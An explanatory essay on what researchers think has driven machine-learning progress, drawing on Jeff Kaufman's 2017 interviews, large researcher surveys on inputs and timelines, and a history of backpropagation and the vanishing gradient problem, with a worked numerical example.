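# What machine-learning researchers say drives AI progress: hardware, data, ideas and funding, and what follows for AI timelines

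## What did the interviewed researchers say about progress in AI?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers in the field disagree about what has driven its progress: faster and cheaper computer chips, larger collections of examples, better ideas, or more money. The disagreement matters for forecasting because these four things grow at different speeds, and someone who knows which of them was in short supply has a better basis for guessing what comes next.

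Most of these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units, or artificial neurons. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights determine what the network does, and a training program sets them automatically. The program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. It finds the right direction for each weight using backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to each weight's contribution to it. Chatbots learn from text in much the same way. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, explained in the university's *Are AI chatbots off the rails* (2023) that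 they train on billions of words and learn which words tend to follow which others in a given context.

Training data are the examples a system learns from. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run the system, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A laboratory can get more compute by waiting for better chips or buying more now. Methods are everything else, including the learning algorithm, the network design and the training recipe, and they are what researchers usually mean by "ideas" or "breakthroughs". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and an AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI or something close to it will arrive.

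### Kaufman's project

In July 2017 the programmer Jeff Kaufman set aside about a month to work out whether AI smarter than people posed a risk that deserved priority. Some people were sure that it did, while mainstream machine-learning researchers saw no use in working on it, at least for now. In *Superintelligence Risk Project*, Kaufman (2017) wrote that he did not think anyone really knew why the two groups disagreed so much. The first possible explanation he listed was that they might disagree about how likely it is that AGI needs only current approaches, fairly straightforward extensions and a lot of scaling (larger networks, more data, more compute).

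Kaufman (2017) sorted opinion into three camps in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update*, written a week into the project. He thought most machine-learning researchers considered AGI too distant for anyone to tell what it would be like. People who worked directly on AGI more often believed that it might come soon from systems like the existing ones, or that lessons from existing systems would carry over. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its supporters wanted a theory of intelligence and decision-making first. The main disagreement between researchers who called safety work premature and those who wanted to make current systems safer seemed to him to be whether AGI would resemble the systems of 2017.

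Kaufman wrote eleven posts before his conclusion, and four of them are notes on conversations with researchers.

### An industry researcher: hardware and data

One of the four researchers, who is anonymous in Kaufman's *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017), worked at one of the main industry laboratories. This researcher made four claims.

1. Hardware and data account for almost all of the limit on progress in machine learning. With the hardware and data of 2017, the researchers of the mid-1950s would have reached roughly the 2017 state of the field in ten to twenty years.
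2. Backpropagation is an example. Researchers knew how to train networks of many layers decades before they had the computing power to make such networks useful.
3. AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was less of a jump than people think. A company saw promising results and put far more engineers and hardware on the problem than anyone had before. On academic budgets the work would have taken nearly the ten years that people had expected.
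4. Neglected research areas catch up. After a few years of faster hardware, an area that people had passed over is full of easy results, and researchers come and collect them.

In the thought experiment about the 1950s, a researcher with a modern data centre and the contents of the internet would still have needed ten to twenty years of work. The period from 1955 to 2017 is 62 years, so on this view the other 42 to 52 years, or 68 to 84 percent, were spent waiting for machines and data. That leaves 16 to 32 percent for ideas. "Almost entirely" is a strong phrase for the role of machines and data if ideas may account for nearly a third of the time.

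The 42 to 52 years of "waiting" are the calendar time that better equipment would have saved, and researchers kept working on methods during those years while chips improved. The ten to twenty years already assume the better equipment. Much of machine learning proceeds by trial and error, and a researcher with a 2017 cluster can test in an afternoon an idea that nobody could have tested on a machine from 1960. Fast hardware therefore shortens the search for methods too, so "hardware years" and "idea years" are not separate quantities and can't simply be added.

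Kaufman does not record how many people the researcher had in mind. Ten to twenty years of thought by a field as large as that of 2017 is far more than the same span by the small group who worked on AI in the 1950s, and would suggest that ideas take considerably more work. The claim also does not separate hardware from data. The two are hard to separate historically, because the mass of digital text and photographs is partly a product of cheap computers.

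Backpropagation illustrates the claim well. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their well-known paper on it in 1986, as MIT Technology Review recounts, long before the technique became the basis of an industry. But one example of a method that came before its hardware shows only that the hardware was necessary. To justify "almost entirely", one would also have to know that no other important method was missing in the meantime.

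The Go example suggests that engineers matter as well as hardware and data. If a company saved most of a decade partly by hiring more of them, then skilled labour was scarce too. The researcher's position is still consistent if hardware sets the earliest possible date for a result and money determines how close to that date anyone gets. This seems to be what the researcher meant, since in Kaufman's summary AlphaGo could not have come earlier because the hardware did not exist yet, and it came as early as it did only because of a massive use of resources. On that reading, "hardware" covers both the general progress of chips and one buyer's willingness to pay for a lot of them.

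Kaufman doubted the claim that neglected areas catch up, which he thought depends on what fraction of the best research directions people pursue. If the fraction is high, neglect is temporary, because someone will take up a direction as soon as the hardware allows. If it is low, a good direction can go unexplored for years after the hardware is ready, and an outsider who funds it changes what the field knows. This bears on "differential technology development", the attempt to make safety-relevant parts of a technology advance sooner than the rest, which the researcher expected to work poorly. Kaufman saw a large difference between the researcher's view and that of Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, who had told him that there were many more promising directions than researchers. Amodei's remark also counts against the broader claim, because it implies that a shortage of people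 is at least one of the field's limits.

### Littman and Wiedenbeck: missing concepts

In *Conversation with Michael Littman*, Kaufman (2017) reports that Littman expected machines to become as smart as humans at some point, though he was not certain of it. Littman thought this was far off, probably in years and also in the amount of technical and conceptual work required. Kaufman asked him about "prosaic AGI", AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for AGI built with current techniques, mainly deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (training in which a system tries actions and receives a reward for successful ones), without anyone learning anything new about how intelligence works. Littman did not think this was possible.

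Part of his reason was that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had turned out more brittle than he expected when he began to work with it. When he tried to reproduce results, he often found that the systems did much worse unless a whole set of parameters was in just the right range. This evidence is first-hand, but it comes from the systems of 2017.

His other reason, which he emailed to Kaufman, was more general. Physicists can infer the structure of distant galaxies from what they know nearby, and can project what happens when more energy or gravity is concentrated in one place. Littman thought that people worried about AI risk were treating intelligence as a similar quantity and making "a deeply unsubstantiated leap" from more raw computation to more of whatever makes intelligence powerful. The objection has some force, because extrapolation needs either a theory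 or a well-tested regularity. Researchers have since found something like such a regularity in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. Part of the objection still holds, because they have not shown that a model's error measures intelligence.

Bryce Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, held similar views. He told Kaufman that as researchers answer deep questions about what intelligence is, they will build very different systems. He expected deep learning, if it survives in those systems at all, to solve specific problems within them rather than be a critical component. His most concrete argument concerned utility functions, which assign each outcome a number according to how much someone prefers it. Economists use them because the mathematics is manageable, but Wiedenbeck thought they describe people's behavior badly,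 and he doubted that systems which learn human preferences in this form would lead to AGI. Kaufman tried to explore further why AGI would look so different, but the two "couldn't make progress there" (Kaufman 2017, *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck*), so Wiedenbeck's view remains an informed intuition supported by only part of an argument.

Littman and Wiedenbeck's views are mostly compatible with the anonymous researcher's. The anonymous researcher was explaining the six decades before 2017, while the two professors were estimating how much work remained. Hardware could have set the pace up to 2017 even if the next stage needs concepts that nobody has. The views conflict only if one assumes the historical pattern will continue, so that new concepts arrive fairly promptly whenever the hardware is ready for them. Kaufman reports no such forecast from the anonymous researcher, and no opinion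 on whether current methods would be enough for AGI. The anonymous researcher and Littman also reached similar conclusions about whether to work on distant AI now. Littman thought such work premature because too many breakthroughs lay in between, and the anonymous researcher saw no sense in trying to influence the field more than a few years out because hardware would let neglected areas catch up anyway.

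Littman's later statements help show what he doubted. He went on to direct the National Science Foundation's division for AI and related fields, and then became Brown's first associate provost for AI (Baek, 2025, *Brown Alumni Magazine Interviews Michael Littman About His New Role*). In the 2023 interview with Brown University, he called intelligence a computational process and said that a computer can carry out any such process. By then, at least, he was sure that a human-like machine was possible in principle, a firmer view than he had given Kaufman. He added that nobody yet knew how to build one. His view of brittleness also changed. In Digital Disruption's *This Is Why Everything You Know About AI Is Wrong*, recorded before he returned to Brown in the summer of 2025, he recalled that earlier waves of AI had failed in the messy real world and said that the current wave seemed able to handle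 it. He still thought the tools were much better suited to supporting people at work than to replacing them.

### Amodei: perhaps scaling is enough

In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Kaufman (2017) reports that Amodei described two possibilities without giving probabilities for them. AGI might take a long time, perhaps because it needs a lot more computational power or many new breakthroughs in learning. Or it might come quickly, perhaps because it needs only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling. Amodei said researchers had made much more progress on prediction and action than on giving systems complex goals, and he was concerned that a short path to AGI would leave less time for work on goals to catch up.

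Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, remembers his position at the time as firmer than Kaufman's notes suggest. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still held a hypothesis he had written up in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to it, clever new techniques matter little and about seven things matter a lot: raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as the system grows, and two factors related to numerical stability during training. He gave the date from memory, and it is at least imprecise, since he also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. In the same interview he said his confidence was about fifty-fifty in 2019, when he first saw scaling at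 work, which fits the conditional tone of Kaufman's notes better than the word "hypothesis" does.

The list is more balanced than its title suggests. Two items, raw compute and length of training, are compute, and two more are data. The other three, the objective and the two stability items, are methods in the ordinary sense, because researchers had to find an objective that scales and a way to keep large networks from failing numerically during training. Amodei and the anonymous researcher therefore agree that the supply of compute and data accounted for most of the progress. Both give ideas a smaller role, which Amodei describes as a short list of things to get right and the anonymous researcher as a decade or two of research.

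Nine years on, researchers still have not settled the question. In a lecture at Brown University, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun said that human-like intelligence needs a new approach and that large language models (the networks behind chatbots) are not the future of AI (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose 2012 work did much to show the power of scale, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the field was now back to research, "just with big computers" (Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). If he is right, the anonymous researcher and Littman both described something real, but whose account fits better depends on the period.

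### The limits of four conversations

The public record of these interviews consists of Kaufman's summaries, which are in his own words and, apart from Littman's email, include little that an interviewee wrote. He said he would need much deeper knowledge of machine learning to understand the core questions better. His interpretation also changed during the project. On 11 July, Kaufman (2017), in *Technical Distance to AGI*, guessed that the largest disagreement was over how likely systems much like the current ones were to lead to AGI soon. A week later, Kaufman (2017), in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II*, called a version of that guess incorrect.

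The hardware-and-data view comes from one person, an anonymous friend of Kaufman's. Kaufman knew the friend from outside effective altruism, the movement where much of the concern about AI risk developed, so he thought the conversation was closer to a random sample of researchers. That gives some protection against hearing only from people already worried about AI. But the friend is only one researcher, and works at a laboratory with far more hardware than a university has, where they may well see hardware make the difference every day. Because the friend is anonymous, nobody can check their expertise or ask whether they have since changed their mind, as one can with Littman and Amodei.

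The four published sets of notes also cover only a small part of what Kaufman heard, since he thanked fifteen people by name and several others who had spoken to him anonymously in his closing post, *Superintelligence Risk Project: Conclusion* (Kaufman, 2017). He let each interviewee choose between no write-up, an anonymous one and a named one, and they could change their minds even after he had prepared a draft. One person decided against any publication after a lot of back and forth over the wording. Summarising all the conversations, Kaufman wrote that highly qualified researchers held "massively different views" on how capable machine-learning systems were, how capable they would soon be and how anyone could influence their development.

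The interviews therefore show that serious researchers held each of these positions in 2017, and roughly why, but not how common each position was. Kaufman had looked at the published surveys of AI researchers for help with AI timelines, and his main impression was that respondents had answered without thinking very hard.

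## Do larger samples of researchers agree?

Researchers in larger samples agree with Kaufman's anonymous researcher more about how the causes rank than about how much they differ in importance. They rank cheaper computation as the main driver of progress across the field, but they also give a lot of credit to data, funding and algorithms. When asked what holds back their own projects, they tend to point to a shortage of skilled people.

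The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. With outside collaborators, it has surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the fourth round only in September 2026, and the results below come mostly from the second and third. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the group wrote that summer to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and that 738 of them (17 percent) replied. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports on the October 2023 round, which covered six publication venues, offered each participant $50 and received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses (15 percent). Most questions went to a random subset of participants, so a given result usually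 rests on far fewer people than these totals.

### Half as much of each input

AI Impacts asked participants how much less progress in AI capabilities they would have expected if the past decade had brought less of some input. This resembles the anonymous researcher's thought experiment about the 1950s. The table shows the median answers from 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the 2023 answers as a chart and describes their ranking in words. The table's last column follows that description.

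| Input | What participants imagined | Median loss of progress, 2022 | Expected loss in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% | Largest |
| Training data | Half as much effort on the size and availability of datasets | 50% | In between |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress, for instance insights half as frequent | 50% | One of the two smallest |
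| Funding | Half the budget, in universities and in industry | 35% | In between |
| Researcher effort | Half as many researchers, of the same quality | 25% | One of the two smallest |

If hardware and data explain nearly all progress, the first two rows should have large numbers and the rows below small ones. The 2022 answers fit this pattern except for algorithms, which the median participant thought as important as data. By 2023 algorithms had dropped to the bottom of the ranking with researcher effort, which fits the pattern better. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds and may have persuaded some people of the power of scale, but individual answers varied so widely that the change could also be noise.

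Grace and colleagues concluded from the sizes of the losses that all five inputs seemed to matter substantially. They wrote that the fairly even answers cut "against a common narrative that progress in cheap computing is the dominant driver".

I would be natural to stop there, but the same answers contain a warning.

They saw many more answers of 0% (no difference) and 100% (all progress lost) than they expected, and suspected that some participants had misread the question. The question was how much *less* progress there would have been. A hurried reader could instead give the share of progress that would remain, and write 100% to mean that nothing would change.

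If that happened, it matters a great deal for the "fairly even" result, because reversed answers pull every average towards 50%. Suppose participants believe that halving one input would reduce progress by 80% and halving another would reduce it by 20%. If a quarter of them answer the wrong way round, the averages come out at 65% and 35%, halving the difference between them. Misreading would therefore make the five inputs look more alike than participants think they are. Nobody knows how many participants, if any, reversed their answers.

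Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues were more cautious in the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. They moved the question to an appendix and cut the sentence about the common narrative. They kept the ranking, with cheaper computation first, as well as the remark that every input contributed substantially and the warning about misreadings. They also say they excluded no answers to this question, so any reversed answers are still in the averages.

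The hardware question describes a larger cut than some of the others. The funding question halves every budget. In the hardware question, costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20, so at the end of the period a dollar buys only a quarter of the compute that it really bought, which amounts to two halvings. If each halving removes the same fraction of progress, a 60% loss from two halvings corresponds to about 37% from one (0.63 × 0.63 is roughly 0.4, the part that remains), close to the 35% that participants gave for funding. The conversion is crude, since the hardware shortfall builds up gradually while the budget cut applies every year. Still, much of hardware's lead over funding may come from the size of the cut. Algorithms are a fairer comparison with hardware because both questions halve the rate of improvement. The 2022 medians were 60% for hardware and 50% for algorithms.

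The 60% can't be hardware's share of the credit, because the five medians add up to 220% and the inputs overlap, since the same money buys computers and pays researchers. It is also hard to interpret on its own. A factor of 20 is about 4.3 doublings, and a factor of 5 is about 2.3. If only hardware mattered, and each doubling of compute per dollar brought the same amount of progress, losing two of the 4.3 doublings would reduce progress by 46%. The median answer for hardware was higher than that, even though the median for algorithms was 50%.

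The question measures how sensitive progress is to a cut in each input, while the anonymous researcher's claim was about which input was scarce. If AI needs both fast chips and good algorithms, a cut in either would slow progress badly, and both deserve a high number. This is true even if good algorithms sat unused for most of the decade while everyone waited for chips, as long as the imagined cut is deep enough to eliminate the surplus. So a participant who answered 60% for hardware and 50% for algorithms may or may not agree with the anonymous researcher about which was in short supply.

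In 2022 the median participant thought that halving the number of researchers would have reduced AI progress by only a quarter, while halving algorithmic progress would have reduced it by half. Together these answers suggest that halving the number of researchers would have reduced the supply of good ideas by less than half. Perhaps much research is duplication, or the remaining researchers would have pursued the best directions anyway. This is close to the anonymous researcher's belief that neglected areas catch up, but it fits less well with Amodei's remark that there were many more promising directions than people. However, the medians come from separate questions and need not be consistent with one another.

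### My project and the whole field

For *"The Main Resource is the Human"* (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about the role of compute in their work. More of them pointed to talent than to compute as the main constraint. Academic and industry researchers also differed less than common talk of a "compute divide" between universities and companies suggests. Those who already used a lot of compute worried most about having enough of it.

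This need not contradict the AI Impacts result, where researcher effort had the lowest median in 2022 and cheaper computation the highest. What limits a project is different from what drives a field, so the same person can give different answers about them.

One reason is that researchers choose projects that fit the compute they have. A doctoral student with four graphics processors picks a topic for which four are enough, and is then short of time and skill rather than compute. Asking about the student's current project will therefore miss that compute limited the choice of topic.

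A survey also counts every researcher equally, though some may contribute far more to the field than others. Suppose 95 small projects are short of people and five large ones are short of compute. In a survey of the project leaders, 95 percent would say they lack people. But if the five large projects produce most of the gains in what AI systems can do, compute limits the field. If the large projects mainly apply ideas from the small ones, the limit could instead be people. The survey can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't track what each project led to.

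Researchers' views also depend on what they compare against. Falling hardware prices help everybody at once, so hardly anyone experiences them as an advantage. A researcher who thinks about what is missing compares this year's equipment with what a colleague has or what the next grant might pay for, not with the equipment of ten years ago. An input can feel plentiful because it has grown enormously. But good doctoral students and engineers have not become a hundred times cheaper, and every group leader knows of a position that stayed empty.

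The CSET survey is good evidence against the idea that most AI researchers are waiting for more computers, but weak evidence about what drove the field's progress over a decade, which was the anonymous researcher's subject. The worry among heavy users of compute is relevant because they have the most in common with a researcher at a large industry laboratory. They may understand the frontier better, or they may equally be generalising from whatever they recently ran short of.

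### Would more of the same be enough?

In surveys about future progress, researchers are much more sceptical of scale. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Littman and Wiedenbeck had told Kaufman much the same eight years earlier, so they were probably not outliers on this point.

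The AAAI result, like the two professors' doubts, is compatible with a past in which hardware set the pace. How much it shows about the future depends on what respondents took "current approaches" to mean. By 2025 companies were using reinforcement learning to train language models to work through a problem at length before answering. One respondent might call this more scaling and another the new idea that scaling needed, so the two could give opposite answers while expecting the same future. AGI has no agreed definition either. The society's field also extends beyond deep learning to logic, planning and search, and people who work in those areas have their own reasons to think that neural networks lack something.

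Interviews can explore such reasons in more depth. In 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about advanced AI and its risks. Most expected something like AGI eventually, but their dates varied widely. A minority thought it would never come, most often because they could not see it developing from current progress in AI. This is again a doubt about whether existing methods extend far enough, and these researchers held it before ChatGPT appeared. Gates's 97 interviews show the range of opinion much better than Kaufman's four published sets of notes, though raising the risks of AI in an interview may influence what people say about it.

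Participants in the AI Impacts surveys estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. The thirteen-year shift came between surveys little more than a year apart. Participants who saw language models improve quickly in 2023 may have concluded that existing methods would go further than they had thought, but Grace and colleagues did not ask why they had changed their minds, and most of the 2023 participants had not taken part in 2022.

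These forecasts also suggest how much a question's wording can affect the answers. AI Impacts asked another group of participants when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which ought to be nearly the same event. The 2023 answer was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for high-level machine intelligence. Even the forecast for high-level machine intelligence depended on the phrasing. Participants who were given a probability and asked for a year put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who were given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away. And although the general forecast had moved earlier since 2016, the forecasts for 15 of the 18 specific tasks that appeared in all three surveys had moved later. If phrasing can shift researchers' answers about a date this much, their answers about a hypothetical decade in which conceptual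 insights came half as often should be read with a wide margin of error.

### Who answered

A response rate of 15 percent is normal for a survey of this size, and Grace and colleagues looked into who the other 85 percent were. They also left the details of the subject out of the invitations, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would not be especially likely to sign up. Only 7.6 percent of participants said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, so the sample does not consist mainly of enthusiasts or people who work on AI risk professionally.

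The sample does lean towards universities. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were only 61 percent as common among the respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond. The shortage of industry researchers matters for a question about hardware, because only a few companies train the largest models. Their staff are a small part even of "industry", which also covers everyone who applies machine learning at a bank or a carmaker. The surveys drew their names from published papers, so they left out laboratory employees whose work stayed internal.

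It is hard to tell which way this biases the answers. Staff at the leading laboratories might rate compute higher, because they have watched systems improve as the budget grew. They might also rate methods higher, because they know about unpublished techniques that made large training runs work. Academic and industry participants gave similar median answers on the long-run effects of AI, but that is a poor guide to their opinions on hardware, where their daily experience differs much more.

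Few participants had direct experience of the whole period, either. The question about inputs covered the past ten years, but in 2023 the median participant had worked for five years in the area of AI they knew best. For the first half of the decade, then, many of these experts were relying on others' accounts of the field's history rather than their own memory of what had been scarce. The story of old ideas that had to wait for faster computers is a prominent part of that history.

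## Was backpropagation only waiting for faster computers?

Slow computers explain much of the delay, but not all of it. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make backpropagation widely known in 1986, later said that computers at the time were millions of times too slow for it. But networks with many layers also failed because researchers set them up badly, a problem that faster computers alone don't fix. The method had also existed in some form since 1970 or earlier, but most neural network researchers had never heard of it.

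### How backpropagation works

The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden unit, one output and two weights. The hidden unit multiplies the input *x* by the first weight, *w₁*, and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The output unit multiplies that value by the second weight, *w₂*. Suppose *x* is 1, *w₁* starts at 0, *w₂* starts at 1, and the correct output is 1.

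1. **Forward pass.** The hidden unit computes *w₁x* = 0, and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. The output *y* is therefore 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
2. **Error.** A common measure is half the squared difference from the target, here ½ × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125. Its slope with respect to the output is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which means that a small increase in the output lowers the error by half that amount.
3. **Backward pass.** The chain rule of calculus gives the slope of a series of steps as the product of the slopes of the individual steps. For *w₂* this is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, where the second 0.5 is the hidden unit's output. For *w₁* the path is longer. The slope of −0.5 gets multiplied by *w₂* (1), by the slope of the sigmoid at 0 (0.25) and by the input (1), which makes −0.125.
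4. **Update.** Each weight moves against its slope. With a step size of 1, *w₂* rises to 1.25 and *w₁* to 0.125.

A second forward pass now gives an output of about 0.66 and an error of about 0.056, less than half of what it was.

Large networks go through the same four steps. Backpropagation saves work in the third because the program computes the −0.5 once and uses it for both weights. In a network with many layers, each layer reuses the slopes from the layer after it, so a single sweep from back to front gives the slope for every weight. The sweep takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. The crude alternative is to change one weight slightly, run the whole network again to see how the error changes, and repeat this for every other weight.

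Backpropagation can save a lot of compute. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a network with 9,760 weights to read handwritten digits, which took three days. Nudging the weights one at a time would have needed about 9,760 forward passes for each update, while backpropagation needed the equivalent of three. Training would have taken around 3,250 times as much work, or about 27 years instead of three days. Cleverer alternatives would have been faster, but it is hard to call an idea with this effect a minor addition to the hardware.

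### Who found it, and when

Leibniz wrote down the chain rule in 1676. Around 1960, engineers working on control theory, the mathematics of steering a rocket or an aircraft, began to use it in a way similar to backpropagation. They worked backwards from the end of a flight to find how a small change in steering would alter that end. Henry Kelley published one such method in 1960 and Arthur Bryson another in 1961. The online essay *backstory of backpropagation* argues that control theorists of the 1950s already had a method that needed only a slight generalisation to become backpropagation.

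Seppo Linnainmaa published the general algorithm behind backpropagation in 1970, in a master's thesis written in Finnish. His version worked for any network of connected calculations, but he did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos, who did see that connection, developed the method during his doctoral work in the early 1970s. He remembers that his supervisors did not believe in it at first and told him to write his thesis on a small piece they could understand (Mind Matters' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021)). He later dated his general formulation to 1974, the year of the thesis (Werbos (1988), in *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model*), but did not publish its use for neural networks until the early 1980s. He had earlier proposed a joint paper to Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher and a critic of neural networks, but Minsky was not interested.

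David Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation around 1982, unaware of the earlier work, and David Parker and LeCun developed their own versions soon afterwards. The 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the method widely known. They explained it clearly and showed by experiment that a network's hidden layers learned useful features of the data.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, disputes how credit for backpropagation is usually given. In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), he complains that several people who republished the method in the 1980s did not cite their predecessors, even in later surveys. Hinton does not claim to have invented it, and when the dispute resurfaced in 2020, he wrote that press reports naming him as the inventor were "completely wrong" (Synced (2020)). The remaining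 dispute is over who should have cited whom, and whether the credit belongs to the general algorithm, the proposal to use it on neural networks, or the experiments that convinced people.

The dates matter to the anonymous researcher's claim because they show how long backpropagation was held up and by what. Kaufman wrote that "we" had the method for decades, and that holds for any of the possible starting dates. A network called AlexNet won over the field of computer vision in 2012, which was 52 years after Kelley's work, 42 after Linnainmaa's and 26 after the 1986 paper. But for the first sixteen years after Linnainmaa's thesis, hardly any of the people who built neural networks had the method. Werbos lacked a receptive audience at least as much as he lacked a computer.

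Hardware may still have helped backpropagation gain acceptance. Schmidhuber points out that compute became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, and that the first desktop computers had by then reached the wealthier laboratories. This made it much easier to run experiments, which persuade sceptics more readily than derivations do.

It is also not entirely clear when the wait for faster computers ended, because small networks trained with backpropagation were soon doing useful, if narrow, tasks on the computers of the time. LeCun's digit reader came only three years after the 1986 paper. Other researchers used backpropagation to turn English text into speech in 1987, to steer a vehicle in 1989 and to play backgammon at a high level in 1992.

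### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

The best experimental support for the hardware view comes from *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010). They used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The methods that did best on it had become steadily more elaborate, and Cireşan and colleagues wondered whether one could instead just train a very large plain network with ordinary backpropagation. Hardly anyone had tried this because it would take weeks or months on a normal processor.

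They used a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip developed for video games that performs many simple calculations at once. They trained five networks with two to nine hidden layers and 1.3 to 12.1 million weights. Before each pass through the training set, they slightly rotated, stretched and warped all the images, in part to imitate the small uncontrolled movements of a hand. As a result, they rarely trained a network on exactly the same image twice.

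The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous best results, 39 and 40 errors, had both needed more complex methods. Training took about 115 hours on the GPU, which ran backpropagation some 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The same run would have taken about half a year on the ordinary processor. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected the future to belong to methods that combine the two.

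A lead of four digits in 10,000 could easily be luck, but the finding doesn't depend on that lead. A plain network that only matched the elaborate ones would still show that the elaborations were unnecessary for this task. The task is also easy, with small, tidy images and only ten possible answers. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) also attributes the record mainly to computing power, but Schmidhuber wrote it, and he was one of the four people who set the record.

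Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, gave a similar account in a 2020 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*). He had believed that backpropagation would work, and his main doubt was whether there would be enough compute for a convincing result. Alex Krizhevsky then removed that doubt by writing extremely fast GPU code for the kind of network they wanted. But Sutskever also traced his confidence to a new idea. He said he first realised how powerful deep networks were in 2010, when James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch with a new optimisation method.

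Faster hardware also reduced the importance of "pre-training", a celebrated idea that had partly been a way around a shortage of compute. In pre-training, each layer of a network first learns the structure of unlabelled data, and backpropagation makes only the final adjustments. From 2006, many researchers thought that networks with many layers needed it. In *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton presented it as a cure for the shortage of labelled examples and the difficulty of optimising weights, the two problems that had put deep networks out of favour. Cireşan and colleagues did not use pre-training in their networks. Hinton later wrote in the slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* that optimisation works without pre-training, although it still helps when labelled data are scarce.

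In *Deep Learning Hardware*, the slides for a talk to chip designers, LeCun (2019) called the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware" and began with the perceptron, an early learning machine whose weights were dials turned by motors. That is a weaker claim than "almost entirely constrained by hardware", because it leaves open whether something besides hardware was also necessary.

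### Why networks with many layers would not train

In the worked example, the slope for the first weight was half the slope for the second, partly because of the sigmoid, whose own slope is at most 0.25. Each sigmoid layer therefore multiplies the error signal by at most a quarter as the signal passes back through it. If the weights neither enlarge nor shrink the signal, ten layers leave at most (¼)¹⁰ of it, or about one part in a million. The layers nearest the input then barely change, even though all the later layers depend on what they extract. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem ("gradient" is the collective name for the slopes), and Sepp Hochreiter analysed it in 1991. Larger weights can offset the loss, but the signal may then grow from layer to layer until training breaks down.

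A faster computer can in principle make up for a weak signal by taking more steps. But making up for a factor of a million this way would use up decades of hardware progress, and a few extra layers would use up several more decades. Changing the function inside each unit can strengthen the signal with one line of code, and this is the clearest sense in which backpropagation was not only waiting for faster computers.

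Researchers eventually settled on several remedies.

- **Initialisation.** They choose the size of the random starting weights so that a signal keeps about the same strength from layer to layer.
- **Rectified linear units.** These replace the sigmoid with a simpler function that outputs 0 for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. Its slope for positive inputs is 1, so an active unit passes the whole error signal back.
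- **Normalisation.** The network rescales the numbers inside it during training, so that they stay in a range where the units respond well.
- **Residual connections.** Each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. The error signal can then travel back along the additions without passing through every layer. In 2015 this and a closely related design made it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers, where the limit had been a few tens.

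Dropout, which usually appears on the same list, solves a different problem, which is that a large network can memorise its training examples and then do badly on new ones. During training, dropout switches off a random half of the hidden units for each example, so that no unit can rely on particular other units.

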